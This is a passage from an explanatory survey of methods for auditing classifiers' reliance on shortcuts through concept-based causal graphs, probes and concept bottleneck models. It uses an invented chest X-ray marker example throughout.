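The template has an arrow from every named concept to the prediction, and no test can remove these arrows. The regression can make an effect small, but it can't show that a concept merely accompanies another. The two ways of building the graph also gave different results for the same classifier, so the differences came from the method. For dinner cutlery with planted colours, they found similar concepts but ranked them in nearly opposite order for one of the two networks. They generally agreed less on photographs of more cluttered scenes.

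### Supplying the graph and measuring its arrows

Other methods take the graph as given and estimate how much influence passes along each arrow. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, start with a classifier's scores, a table of yes/no concepts, and a graph from experts or from a causal discovery algorithm. They then train a second model to predict the concepts and the classifier's score from the input, using the graph's arrows. Each concept's probability depends on a part of its own and on its causes in the graph:

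logit(concept) = constant + own part + Σ weight · logit(cause),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The classifier's score follows the same formula without a part of its own. In the global version, each arrow has one weight for all inputs. In the local version, the weights vary from input to input.

Moreira and colleagues measure fidelity as 1 minus the average gap between the second model's score and the classifier's. For a classifier that recognises warblers, fidelity on test images was about 94 per cent for the global version and 99 per cent for the local one. For a network that detects fraudulent purchases, the figures were about 97 and 99 per cent.

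These figures are less impressive than they seem. Only 12.6 per cent of the bird photographs show warblers, so if the classifier's scores average about that much, a model that always predicted zero would have a fidelity of about 87 per cent. The local version also receives the classifier's actual score when it calculates its weights. Moreira and colleagues attribute its higher fidelity to this, so that fidelity is weak evidence for its graph.

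DiConStruct also requires that the concepts account for everything the classifier uses, and that their "own parts" be independent of one another. In the X-ray example, a table without a hospital column would probably violate this independence, because the hospital affects both the marker and opacity. The second model can give an arrow in the supplied graph a weight near zero, but it cannot add a missing arrow.

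Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine a supplied graph with edited images. They calculate the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that changing a concept would be enough to change the prediction. For a classifier that judges whether a face is young (Ŷ = 1) or old (Ŷ = 0), the probability for grey hair is

P(Ŷ = 0 after do(grey hair = 1) | grey hair = 0, Ŷ = 1).

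This measure covers only faces without grey hair that the classifier labels young. Bjøru and colleagues estimated it by using an image generator to give celebrity portraits grey hair. The estimate was 0.318 for adding grey hair, compared with 0.002 for adding glasses and 0.000 for removing makeup. Grey hair had more effect on men's faces (0.580) than on women's (0.181). But the generated grey-haired faces were of poorer quality than the others, so the classifier may have responded partly to flaws in the images.

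Arrows between concepts also affect the probability of sufficiency. A second classifier judged whether a face was attractive. Among young women without makeup whom it judged unattractive, adding makeup had a probability of sufficiency of 0.410. That calculation also allowed a pointed nose and arched eyebrows to change, because in the supplied graph makeup influences whether a person appears to have them. When only makeup changed, the probability was 0.353. An auditor checking whether the classifier relies on makeup itself needs this lower figure.

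The supplied graph was partly guesswork, based on correlations in the data and a language model's judgement about which concept in each pair was the cause. It included an arrow from gender to smiling, which Bjøru and colleagues admit may only reflect how the photographs were selected.

### Rewriting texts to fill gaps in the table

A table from real data may have few examples of an informative combination, such as opacity without a marker. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, produce the missing combinations by rewriting texts. The classifier is a language model, and it does most of the work itself:

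1. The model classifies each text, and its answers replace the labels.
2. It looks at small batches of texts and suggests concepts that separate the predicted classes. For each text, it then records which classes each concept supports, if any. The method drops concepts that seldom favour some classes over others.
3. It rewrites each text to strengthen or weaken one concept's support for a class. For a patient whose headache gets worse in the light, it might delete the light, which points to migraine. The method keeps a rewrite if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. Otherwise, the model gets up to five more attempts. The rewriting continues for 11 rounds.
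4. An algorithm called σ-CG learns a graph from the enlarged table. It allows cycles, because concepts inside a language model might influence one another in both directions. As in FCI, the prediction may have no outgoing arrows.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tried this with three models, which diagnosed invented patients, judged the sentiment of film reviews and chose the better of two answers to a question. They had no true graph to compare with, so they checked whether the concepts with arrows into the prediction predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. In the table, the first figure is the accuracy using the graph's concepts and the second is the average for the other sets.

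| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The graph's concepts predict the answers better in every comparison, but by modest margins, and some of the other sets are smaller and contain less information. Good prediction doesn't show causation either, since the marker predicts model A's answers well. For diagnosis, even the graph's concepts fail to predict about a third of the answers, so the models were probably using something else as well.

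For the diagnosis task, all three models produced the concepts fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, which are close to the symptoms used to generate the patients. For film reviews, the only concept all three produced was "enjoyment". The graphs for Gemini and Qwen eventually stopped changing as more rewritten texts were added, but small differences persisted for GPT-OSS. This suggests that there were enough texts for Gemini and Qwen, though a stable graph can still be wrong.

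The model that makes the prediction also records which classes each concept supports, and it may describe the symptoms in a way that fits a diagnosis it is already likely to give. The prediction would then influence the concept, which the method assumes cannot happen. FCI on X-rays does not have this problem, because a radiologist's record of opacity cannot depend on a classifier's answer. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the model's descriptions may not be faithful and suggest checks by people or other models.

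They also assume that a text influences the prediction only through the listed concepts. But in their own data, swapping the order of the two answers changed the model's choice in more than 30 per cent of cases. Answer order is a very clear example of an irrelevant concept, yet it does not appear in the concept lists they show. They presented each pair in both orders to balance out the effect, which keeps it from distorting the graph but also means that the graph does not show the shortcut.

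### Removing concepts one at a time

An auditor who can edit images does not need to infer every arrow from correlations. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) collects the results of many edits in a graph. A multimodal language model proposes concepts for each image, a second model outlines them, and a third erases them one at a time and fills in the gap. Each concept's score is the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence in the class it originally predicted.

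The graph connects each image to its concepts, its predicted class and the result of each edit. A database query can then answer questions such as "which concepts lower the confidence for this class most, on average?" The graph records experiments, so it has no arrows inferred from independence tests and does not require the faithfulness assumption.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that needs access to a network's activations. On 15,380 images, removing an OCCAM concept lowered one standard network's confidence by 47 per cent on average, compared with 44 per cent for CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept in each image lowered it by 94 per cent for OCCAM and 84 per cent for CE-FAM. They also removed up to three influential concepts from images before classifying them with the vision-language models CLIP and SigLIP. One CLIP model's accuracy fell from 0.69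 to 0.23 after one removal and to 0.07 after three. SigLIP's fell from 0.78 to 0.29 after one and to 0.14 after three.

A large drop in confidence can occur without a shortcut. For a class of parrots, broad concepts such as "parrot", "avian" and "macaw" had the largest effects, while "beak" and "eye" had little effect. A language model summarising the results suggested that the classifier was not relying mainly on the beak or eyes. But erasing "macaw" presumably erases the whole bird, which should reduce any working classifier's confidence. The percentages also count a rise in confidence as zero, so edits that randomly raise or lower the score still produce a positive average drop.

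The names of the concepts also need careful interpretation. For pictures of volleyball, SigLIP and one of the CLIP models responded to "smiling faces", and SigLIP also responded to "youth". Both concepts look like shortcuts because neither has much to do with the sport. However, an image has no separate region for youth, so the edit probably erased the young players themselves, removing some of the evidence of a volleyball match.

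## Comparing the model's graph with what should matter

A concept graph shows which concepts a classifier uses. To judge whether any of them are faults, an auditor needs a reference graph of the concepts that should influence the answer. Comparing the two graphs is mostly routine, but finding a reference graph that does not contain the model's mistake is harder.

### Sorting the arrows

The comparison takes four steps:

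1. Line up the nodes. Both graphs need the same concepts, so the auditor may have to merge "infiltration" and "consolidation" in one graph to match "lung opacity" in the other. The model's prediction takes the place of the diagnosis.
2. Sort the arrows that point into the prediction. An arrow is shared if both graphs contain it, extra if only the model's graph does, and missing if only the reference does.
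3. Compare strengths, using the concept effect or another measure available for both graphs.
4. Put uncertain arrows in a group of their own, and test them by editing inputs where possible.

If the reference graph describes the world, pneumonia causes opacity, whereas in the model's graph opacity can cause the prediction of pneumonia. Matching the nodes therefore involves reversing the arrow. An effect of the disease counts as a legitimate cause of the prediction unless the auditor's standard of relevance excludes it, as it might exclude a chest tube.

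For an invented pneumonia classifier, model E, the result might look like this:

| Concept | Effect on model E's prediction | Effect in the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.35 | 0.55 | shared, but weaker |
| Fluid around the lung | 0 | 0.15 | missing |
| Metal marker | 0.40 | 0 | extra |
| Brightness of the film | undecided | 0 | uncertain |

The extra arrow from the marker probably indicates a shortcut. The missing arrow from fluid is less worrying, because opacity may already provide most of the evidence that fluid would add. On a small audit set, the arrow may also be missing only because the independence tests were too weak to find it. To check the brightness arrow, the auditor can relearn the graph on resampled data and count how often the arrow appears, as Sani and colleagues did for the bird photographs, or brighten some films and query the model again.

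An arrow that appears in both graphs can still be a fault if it is too strong in the model's graph. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) compares three classifiers that detect abusive language in English. Negative emotion is a useful sign of abuse, but many angry or sad messages are not abusive, so a classifier should not treat negative emotion as sufficient to label a message abusive. The paper's measures rank classifiers by how far they have learned to make this mistake.

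*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a related distinction between two words in film reviews. "Titanic" may appear with praise only because search engines return positive reviews of famous films, whereas "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. A reference graph should therefore have an arrow from "not" but none from "Titanic". A model can still make mistakes by using "not" too crudely.

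### What a single distance hides

The usual distance between two causal graphs, the structural Hamming distance, is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other. Here every arrow points into the prediction, so none can be reversed:

distance = number of extra arrows + number of missing arrows.

For model E this is 2, or 3 if brightness turns out to matter. A weighted version adds up the differences in strength, which gives 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.75 without brightness.

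Either number is useful for ranking many models, but neither shows which arrows are wrong. A model that ignored fluid and one other real sign of pneumonia would also have a distance of 2, even though it used no shortcut. In the weighted version, giving opacity an effect that is 0.40 too small adds as much to the distance as giving the marker an effect of 0.40. The auditor should therefore publish the list of arrows with any distance.

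### A radiologist's graph

The most direct reference is an expert's graph. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, asked a radiologist to grade the link between each of 11 findings and each of six diagnoses as strong, weak or absent. One of the six "diagnoses" is that there is nothing relevant to report. Of the 66 possible links, the radiologist marked 10 as strong and 11 as weak. The findings strongly linked to pneumonia are consolidation, pneumonitis and infection. Opacity is only weakly linked, since it also occurs with cancer and heart failure.

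Their classifier, XpertCausal, is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts. Its second stage describes how diseases produce findings. Each disease that is present gets its own chance to produce finding k:

P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) · Π (1 − ηⱼₖ).

The product runs over the diseases the patient has, ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to finding k, and λₖ is the probability that finding k appears without a listed cause. Suppose the link to opacity has a strength of 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.3 for heart failure, and λ is 0.05. A patient with both diseases then shows opacity with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.73. Bayes' rule is then used to infer the diseases from the findings.

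The model could use only the 21 links that the radiologist had allowed. For comparison, Rafferty and colleagues trained a version that could learn all 66. Both used 40,083 X-rays with their written reports. The table shows each version's average link strength in each grade.

| Radiologist's grade | Guided model | Free model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Absent | 0.00 | 0.09 |

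The guided model's zero comes from its design, which rules those links out, not from the data. Its other two averages partly reflect the radiologist's grades, which set the starting values. The free model's averages are better evidence because it started with all links equal and still ended up with the radiologist's order, so the data are mostly consistent with the radiologist's grades.

The free model's absent links have an average strength of 0.09, but a few of them are large errors. The links to "unremarkable" have strengths of 0.46 from a collapsed lung, 0.34 from suspected cancer and 0.28 from heart failure. These three links account for about a quarter of the total strength of the 45 absent links. Rafferty and colleagues attribute such links to correlations peculiar to the dataset. The cause might be how they recorded the concepts. They extracted both findings and diagnoses from the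 reports by matching phrases, and a report that describes a collapsed lung can also describe the heart as unremarkable.

The guided model was the more accurate of the two, scoring 0.80 against 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. An ordinary image classifier scored 0.68. But all the films came from one dataset, so the study doesn't show whether the guided model would also be more accurate at another hospital. A single radiologist created the matrix. The most serious limitation is that the matrix contains only medical findings. It has no row for a metal marker or a scanner, so the comparison could reveal an implausible link between two medical terms but not whether a model relied on signs of the equipment.

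### A graph learned from the labels

An auditor without a radiologist might try to get the reference graph from the data. The auditor would run causal discovery twice on the same table, once with the model's prediction in the last column and once with the label, and compare the two graphs. Any concept the model uses that is not really related to the disease should appear as an extra arrow in the model's graph.

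In the collection of 20,000 films, the marker and the label remain linked even when opacity is held fixed. Among films with opacity, 99 per cent of those with a marker show pneumonia, compared with 23 per cent of those without. The algorithm therefore keeps an edge between marker and label. The table compares three models with this label graph and with an expert's graph, in which only opacity matters. For each film, the third model outputs the true share of pneumonia among films with the same marker and opacity.

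| Model | Compared with the label graph | Compared with the expert's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Uses opacity only | marker missing (distance 1) | no difference (0) |
| Uses the marker only | opacity missing (1) | marker extra, opacity missing (2) |
| Uses both | no difference (0) | marker extra (1) |

A model that relies on the marker matches the label graph perfectly, while the only model that doesn't rely on it fails to match. This happens because training pushes a model towards whatever predicts the labels, and causal discovery finds whatever is correlated with them, so the graphs agree because the training worked.

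The marks on the edges provide some warning. For these three variables, FCI, the discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, would leave both ends of the marker's edge undecided, because the data are consistent with the marker causing pneumonia, pneumonia causing the marker, or a hidden cause of both. An auditor who takes this uncertainty seriously will look for outside knowledge before counting the edge as legitimate.

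If the relevant and irrelevant concepts are perfectly correlated, the labels contain no information about which one the classifier should use, so that information has to come from another source. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) sets up this case on purpose, with photographs in which the kind of bird always matches the background.

The data for the reference graph could come from a hospital that marks its films differently. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) states that training data must include cases where the spurious correlation does not hold, and the same applies here. Suppose a third hospital puts a marker on every second film regardless of diagnosis, and half of its films show pneumonia.

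| Films | Pneumonia, original hospitals | Pneumonia, third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity, marker | 99% | 85% |
| Opacity, no marker | 23% | 85% |
| Clear, marker | 77% | 15% |
| Clear, no marker | 1% | 15% |

At the third hospital, the marker makes no difference once opacity is known. An auditor who keeps only the edges that appear at every site would drop the marker and keep opacity.

Pooling data from many sites is less useful if they all share the practice that makes an irrelevant feature predictive. If every hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand, the appearance of those images will predict disease at all of them. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that, for one class of causal models without cycles, data from two auxiliary environments can be enough to make all models that fit the data give the same answer to every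 counterfactual question. Data from two hospitals with the same markers and the same mix of patients would not help answer these questions.

Causal knowledge can replace data from a third hospital. Someone who knows that technicians place the markers, and that a marker on the skin cannot inflame a lung, can delete the edge without that data. But this knowledge does not come from the table, so the reference is then partly an expert's graph again.

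### Whether the disease causes the concept

Comparing strengths across sites needs care, because a legitimate concept may not predict the label equally well everywhere. At a screening clinic where only 10 per cent of patients have pneumonia, 39 per cent of films with opacity would come from patients with the disease, instead of 85 per cent, even though pneumonia affects the lungs in the same way. The share of pneumonia patients who show opacity is 85 per cent at all the sites, whereas the share with the marker is 95 per cent at the original hospitals and 50 per cent at the third.

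Opacity behaves this way because it is an effect of the disease. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out why the direction matters. They write Z for something that should not affect the prediction and X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had been z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

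For the X-rays, this means adding or removing a marker does not change the prediction on any film. This condition is stricter than a concept effect of zero, which can also occur when opposite changes cancel out.

Nobody observes the same patient's film in both versions, unless someone edits it. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that an invariant classifier must show in ordinary data, and the patterns depend on the causal direction:

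- If the label causes the input, predictions must be independent of Z among inputs with the same label. Their example is a film review, where the reviewer's star rating shapes the text and the genre should not matter.
- If the input causes the label, and Z and the label have a common cause, predictions must be independent of Z over all inputs. Their example is a product review, which readers mark as helpful after reading it. Book reviews might be both more cheerful and more often marked as helpful, which would link sentiment to helpfulness.

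In a third case, the correlation comes from how people selected the data. A collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews might contain only the excellent horror films but most romantic comedies. If the input causes the label and the correlation comes only from this selection, the auditor has to compare inputs with the same label, as in the first case.

X-rays belong with the film reviews, because the disease shapes the image. Applied to the opacity rule and the marker rule from the collection of 20,000 films, the two tests give these results:

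| Share predicted to have pneumonia | Opacity rule: marker / no marker | Marker rule: marker / no marker |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 85% / 85% | 100% / 0% |
| Patients without | 15% / 15% | 100% / 0% |
| All patients | 81.5% / 18.5% | 100% / 0% |

Comparing patients with the same diagnosis flags the marker rule but not the opacity rule. Comparing all patients would flag both, wrongly in the case of the opacity rule. Veitch and colleagues warn of the same error in training, where forcing a model to satisfy the wrong condition can throw away useful information. For example, a pneumonia classifier that had to give marked and unmarked films the same average score would have to ignore much of what the lungs show.

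The same-diagnosis test resembles the check of accuracy by group, but it should use scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The earlier model was equally accurate in all four groups, but it gave a film showing opacity a score of 0.96 with a marker and 0.59 without, so it would fail the test only if the test used scores.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, as Veitch and colleagues stress, because individual effects can cancel out and the data can lack a relevant variable. A good model can also fail the test if the hospital affects the film in another way. If the city hospital admitted more severe cases of pneumonia, opacity would be more common there even among patients with the same diagnosis, and a model that used only opacity would seem to respond to the marker.

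Veitch and colleagues also show that, when the label causes the input, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training data remains the best invariant classifier on data from other distributions. This holds provided that only the spurious link changes and the share of each label stays the same. If the input causes the label, the result needs further assumptions.

### A second model as the reference

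An auditor can look for the effects of one suspected correlation instead of deciding what should matter in general. This requires training a second model of the same design on data without that correlation, for example data in which markers are equally common among sick and healthy patients. An arrow that appears only in the original model's graph is a candidate shortcut.

The auditor runs both models on the same audit set with the same concept columns, so some errors in the columns affect both. When 10 per cent of the opacity entries were wrong, a model that used only the lungs appeared to respond to the marker, with an effect of 0.22. If the second model also shows an effect of 0.22, the auditor knows not to attribute all of the first model's apparent reliance on the marker to the model itself.

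Two networks can also differ by chance, because training starts from random weights. Training several copies of each would show how much of the difference comes from the data. The second model is also a reference for only one correlation. If films of sick patients were brighter in both training sets, both models could rely on brightness, and the comparison would list it as shared.

*Representation Is Not Reliance*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, applies this comparison to image classifiers. The procedure starts with a model trained on data that contain a shortcut and automatically searches its activations for visual patterns that might carry the shortcut. These patterns predicted the class in the biased data but lost their predictive value when the correlation changed. The procedure then looks for the same patterns, defined by the same example images, in a model trained without the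 bias.

The unbiased model also represented the patterns, separating them from one another and locating them in the right parts of the image. When the test data contained the correlation again, the patterns in its activations again predicted the class. An auditor who compared lists of the concepts found inside the two models would therefore have seen little difference.

The return of the pattern's predictive value is weak evidence that the model uses the pattern, since any record of it will predict the class in data where the pattern and the class occur together. The study's interventions are more informative. Weakening the shortcut patterns changed what the model's predictions relied on, and the effect came from particular regions of the image. So in a graph comparison, the arrows into the prediction should be based on interventions or on tests on the prediction itself, not on whether a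 concept is present in the activations.

*Hide and Seek* used a graded series of such models in its experiment with coloured blocks. The model trained without blocks can serve as the reference. A series takes more computation than a pair, but it shows whether the strength of an arrow changes with the strength of the correlation.

### Classifiers with a graph built in

A developer can avoid having to infer the model's graph by building the classifier around one. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, every concept has an arrow to the answer and none to any other concept. The Causal Concept Graph Models of Dominici and colleagues learn a richer graph during training:

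1. An encoder turns the image into a separate set of hidden numbers for each concept and for the answer, which counts as one more node.
2. The model makes a first estimate of every node from that node's hidden numbers.
3. It then predicts each node again from the first estimates of the other nodes, along with the node's own hidden numbers.
4. A table of weights records how much each node contributes to each other node. Training deletes weights below a threshold and penalises loops.

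The remaining weights form the graph. An auditor can read it and set a node to a chosen value to see the effect. For example, if the auditor fixes opacity and switches the hospital, and the prediction stays the same, then within the graph the hospital affects the prediction only through opacity. The graph may not match how causes work in the world, so the auditor still needs a reference to compare it with.

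De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, aim for a graph that matches the world. They first run a causal discovery algorithm on the recorded concepts, which leaves an edge undirected where the data don't determine its direction. A language model with access to documents on the subject then either gives each undirected edge a direction or discards it as spurious, based on the most frequent of ten answers. The classifier has to predict each concept from its causes in the finished graph.

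This applies causal knowledge to the label-graph trap, though a language model might accept a shortcut that sounds plausible. It also moves the comparison to the design stage. An auditor who later finds that the model's graph agrees with medical knowledge has checked only the design, and still has to check that the trained network follows it.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measure how much of the output each concept really carries. Their CCW-Net is a wrapper around an existing network. It represents each concept by a vector whose length records whether the concept is present and whose direction records how it appears. A final layer computes the output from these vectors, and a vector of length zero adds nothing to it. Three training penalties encourage a causal link between concepts and output:

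- Necessity: switching on an absent concept should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: the present concepts alone should reproduce the correct output.
- Independence: the contributions of the separate concepts should add up to the total.

The necessity penalty would be strange in a diagnostic model. A good classifier's pneumonia score should rise when opacity appears on a clear film, and the penalty would discourage that.

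The main test used a simulated aircraft that follows another, with the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". Two of the four are present at any moment. Rountree and colleagues matched similar situations that differed in one concept, swapped the concept vectors between them and recorded how far each swap moved the controls. Concepts that were present accounted for 94.5 per cent of the effect in CCW-Net and 88.1 per cent without the penalties. In an older wrapper, CW-Net, they accounted for 50.0 per cent, as they would if the effect were spread evenly over all four, although CW-Net recognised the concepts almost as accurately as CCW-Net.

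On the bird photographs, present concepts carried 91.3 per cent of the effect in CCW-Net and 41.6 per cent in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The gap is less dramatic than it seems, because even in the ordinary model each present concept had roughly ten times the effect of each absent one. An image contains on average only about 7 of the 112 concepts, so the other 58.4 per cent of the effect was spread over about 105 absent ones.

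A placebo test gives a better idea of how far to trust the graph. Rountree and colleagues added a placebo, a concept that should not affect the output, and retrained the models.

| Task and model | Share of the effect carried by the placebo |
|---|---|
| Aircraft, small encoder, no penalties | 98.2% |
| Aircraft, small encoder, with penalties | 28.2% |
| Aircraft, large encoder, with penalties | 36.2% |
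| Simulated driving, with penalties | 34.6% |

The penalties help, since without them almost the whole effect went through a meaningless placebo concept. But even with them, the placebo carried more than an even split would give it, which is 20 per cent in the aircraft task and 25 per cent in the driving task. No one could have spotted the problem from the usual figures, because the models controlled the aircraft and recognised the real concepts about as well as before. Rountree and colleagues describe CCW-Net as degrading gracefully when the list of concepts is wrong, but they base this on removed and merged concepts, not on the placebo.

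Wrong concept labels had a similar effect. With 10 per cent label noise, the share carried by present concepts in the aircraft task fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent, while accuracy on the pursuit concepts fell only from 96.4 to 96.2 per cent.

### Information that goes around the graph

The placebo could carry so much information because a concept's vector can encode more than the concept itself. Training ties the vector's length to the label but does not constrain its direction, so in these tests the 16 numbers in each concept's vector could also store other facts about the situation.

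*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines this leakage with mutual information. A model's version of a concept leaks if it carries more information about another concept, or about the label, than the true concept does. In the collection of 20,000 films, true opacity carries 0.31 bits of information about the marker and 0.39 bits about the diagnosis. If a model's opacity score carries 0.60 bits about the diagnosis, the extra 0.21 bits must come from something other than true opacity.

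The leaked information could come from the density of the opacity, which a yes-or-no column doesn't record, or from the marker. Leakage about density would be harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such benign leakage is often necessary, because real lists of concepts are incomplete and a model confined to them loses accuracy. The paper also argues that a leaky model can still respond properly when an expert corrects its concepts, if its training includes examples with all the concepts corrected. It sets shortcuts aside as a legitimate worry that affects all neural networks. An auditor, though, needs to find shortcuts, and the leaked information has no label showing whether it describes the density or the marker.

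In some designs, such as Dominici and colleagues' models, the answer node receives hidden numbers taken directly from the image, bypassing the concept nodes. These numbers can include information about the marker, so the graph might show only opacity → prediction even if the prediction also depends on the marker. Setting the marker node to "absent" inside the model would not change the prediction, because the marker would still be in the image and reflected in the hidden numbers.

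De Felice and colleagues' models have a subtler route. Each concept is a weighted sum of its causes, but another network chooses the weights afresh for every image. Suppose the graph contains only opacity → prediction, and the model computes

Ŷ = w · O, with w = 0.9 if the film has a marker and 0.3 if it does not.

Adding a marker to a film with opacity would triple the score, although the marker has no arrow in the graph. De Felice and colleagues prove that their design can approximate any function, whatever the graph. They present this as a strength, and it protects accuracy, but it also means that the graph alone doesn't limit what the classifier can use.

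In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) criticise both designs for not measuring how much the bypass contributes. Their model, CREAM, removes every connection inside the network that would violate the chosen graph. It can include a separate bypass for information missing from the concepts, but training discourages its use, and they measure its contribution.

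They also define leakage in a way that is easy to calculate when the model has no declared bypass:

leakage = model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts,

or zero if that is negative. In the collection of 20,000 films, the best rule based on true opacity is right 85 per cent of the time. A model whose graph contains only opacity but which scores 92 per cent has a leakage of 7 percentage points and must be using something else. A low figure proves less. A model that was poor at recognising opacity could make up the loss with the marker and end at 85 per cent.

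Even a network with every forbidden connection cut has to recognise opacity from the image, and its opacity detector may respond to the marker. The graph would then show the path marker → opacity score → prediction as a legitimate arrow from opacity, and deleting the marker node would not remove this path. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* notes that removing unwanted concepts after training does not prevent shortcuts if the part of the model that recognises concepts is incomplete or mixes them together. Rountree and colleagues likewise limit their claims to the step from concept vectors to output.

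An auditor can test all these routes at once by editing the film instead of the model's concepts. If pasting a marker onto films changes the prediction, a graph with no path from marker to prediction is incomplete, however it was built. The auditor can then locate the route by checking the opacity score for the same films. If the score rises with the prediction, the model is at least partly counting the marker as opacity. If it stays the same, the information is going through a bypass or through the weights.

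## Looking inside the network: what is encoded and what is used

Some concepts, such as a patient's age, are hard to change in an image without changing something else. An auditor with access to a network's activations can work with those instead. The auditor can also follow a concept through the layers and check whether it is still present just before the prediction. However, the auditor usually needs the developer's cooperation to get this access, and then faces the new difficulty of establishing what a pattern of activations represents.

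### From a probe to a concept vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, build a concept activation vector in four steps:

1. Collect images that contain the concept and images that don't. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations of one layer, which gives a list of numbers z for each image.
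3. Train a linear classifier, which finds weights v and a constant b such that v · z + b is positive for images with the concept and negative for the others.
4. Scale the weights so that the vector v has length 1.

The classifier in the third step is a linear probe. Kim and colleagues then calculate whether moving an image's activations in the direction of v would raise the score of a class:

S(x) = ∇h(z) · v,

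where h turns the layer's activations into the class score, and ∇h(z) lists how fast that score rises with each activation. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), reports

TCAV score = (images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class).

A concept with no bearing on the class should score about 0.5. Any set of images, even a random one, produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random comparison images. They discard a concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer, this test removed "dotted" as an apparent influence on the class "zebra".

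A test of TCAV used four networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different proportion of wrong captions for each network. A network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed roughly how much it relied on the picture. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but for cucumbers they sometimes used the picture and sometimes the caption. TCAV's scores matched both patterns. When 50 people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 per cent of the time.

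Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades eye damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade had a fairly high score. The network did often give grade 2 to eyes that should have had grade 1. The doctor they consulted wanted it to give the aneurysms less weight.

### A perfect score for an unused concept

Kim and colleagues made their caption vectors from images in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption, so the vectors could not pick up the animals or objects. An auditor with ordinary X-rays does not have that protection. Suppose model A, the invented classifier that uses only the lungs, has a layer with two activations, one for opacity and one for the marker, each 0 or 1. The model's score rises by 0.80 when the opacity activation goes from 0 to 1 and does not change with the marker activation.

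The auditor makes a marker vector by subtracting the average activations of unmarked films from those of marked films, a common alternative to training a classifier. In the first X-ray collection, opacity appears on 80 per cent of marked films and 20 per cent of the others. The difference is therefore 0.6 for opacity and 1 for the marker, which becomes (0.51, 0.86) at length 1. For every film,

S(x) = 0.80 × 0.51 + 0 × 0.86 = 0.41.

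The marker's TCAV score is 1, the highest possible, even though the model ignores the marker. Repeating the calculation with random films for comparison would not help, because marked films still show more opacity than average, so the vector tilts toward opacity each time. If opacity were equally common in example films with and without a marker, the vector would be (0, 1) and S(x) would be zero.

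The score also uses only the sign of S(x), so a sensitivity of 0.001 on every film would count as much as one of 0.41. Either problem could help explain why TCAV agreed poorly with the effects of hiding concepts in the tests of Hide and Seek.

### Accurate probes for the wrong feature

A probe can read concepts that the network does not use, and its accuracy can also mislead about which concept it has learned to read. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this by building probes that were wrong on purpose:

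1. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept, such as "horse", on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. They ran it on further images without horses and kept 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one.
3. They trained a second probe to separate those 50 mistakes from other images without horses.
4. They tested both probes on the same new images, half of them with horses.

The second probe's training images contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained without images of the concept were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", different objects found in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

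Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary probes comes from spurious correlations. Some of the overlap may have a more legitimate cause. A probe for horses could classify a cow as a horse because of its legs and body, which are reasonable evidence of a horse. A second experiment addresses this objection by keeping the object and replacing the background with a random one.

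| How they obtained the vector | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
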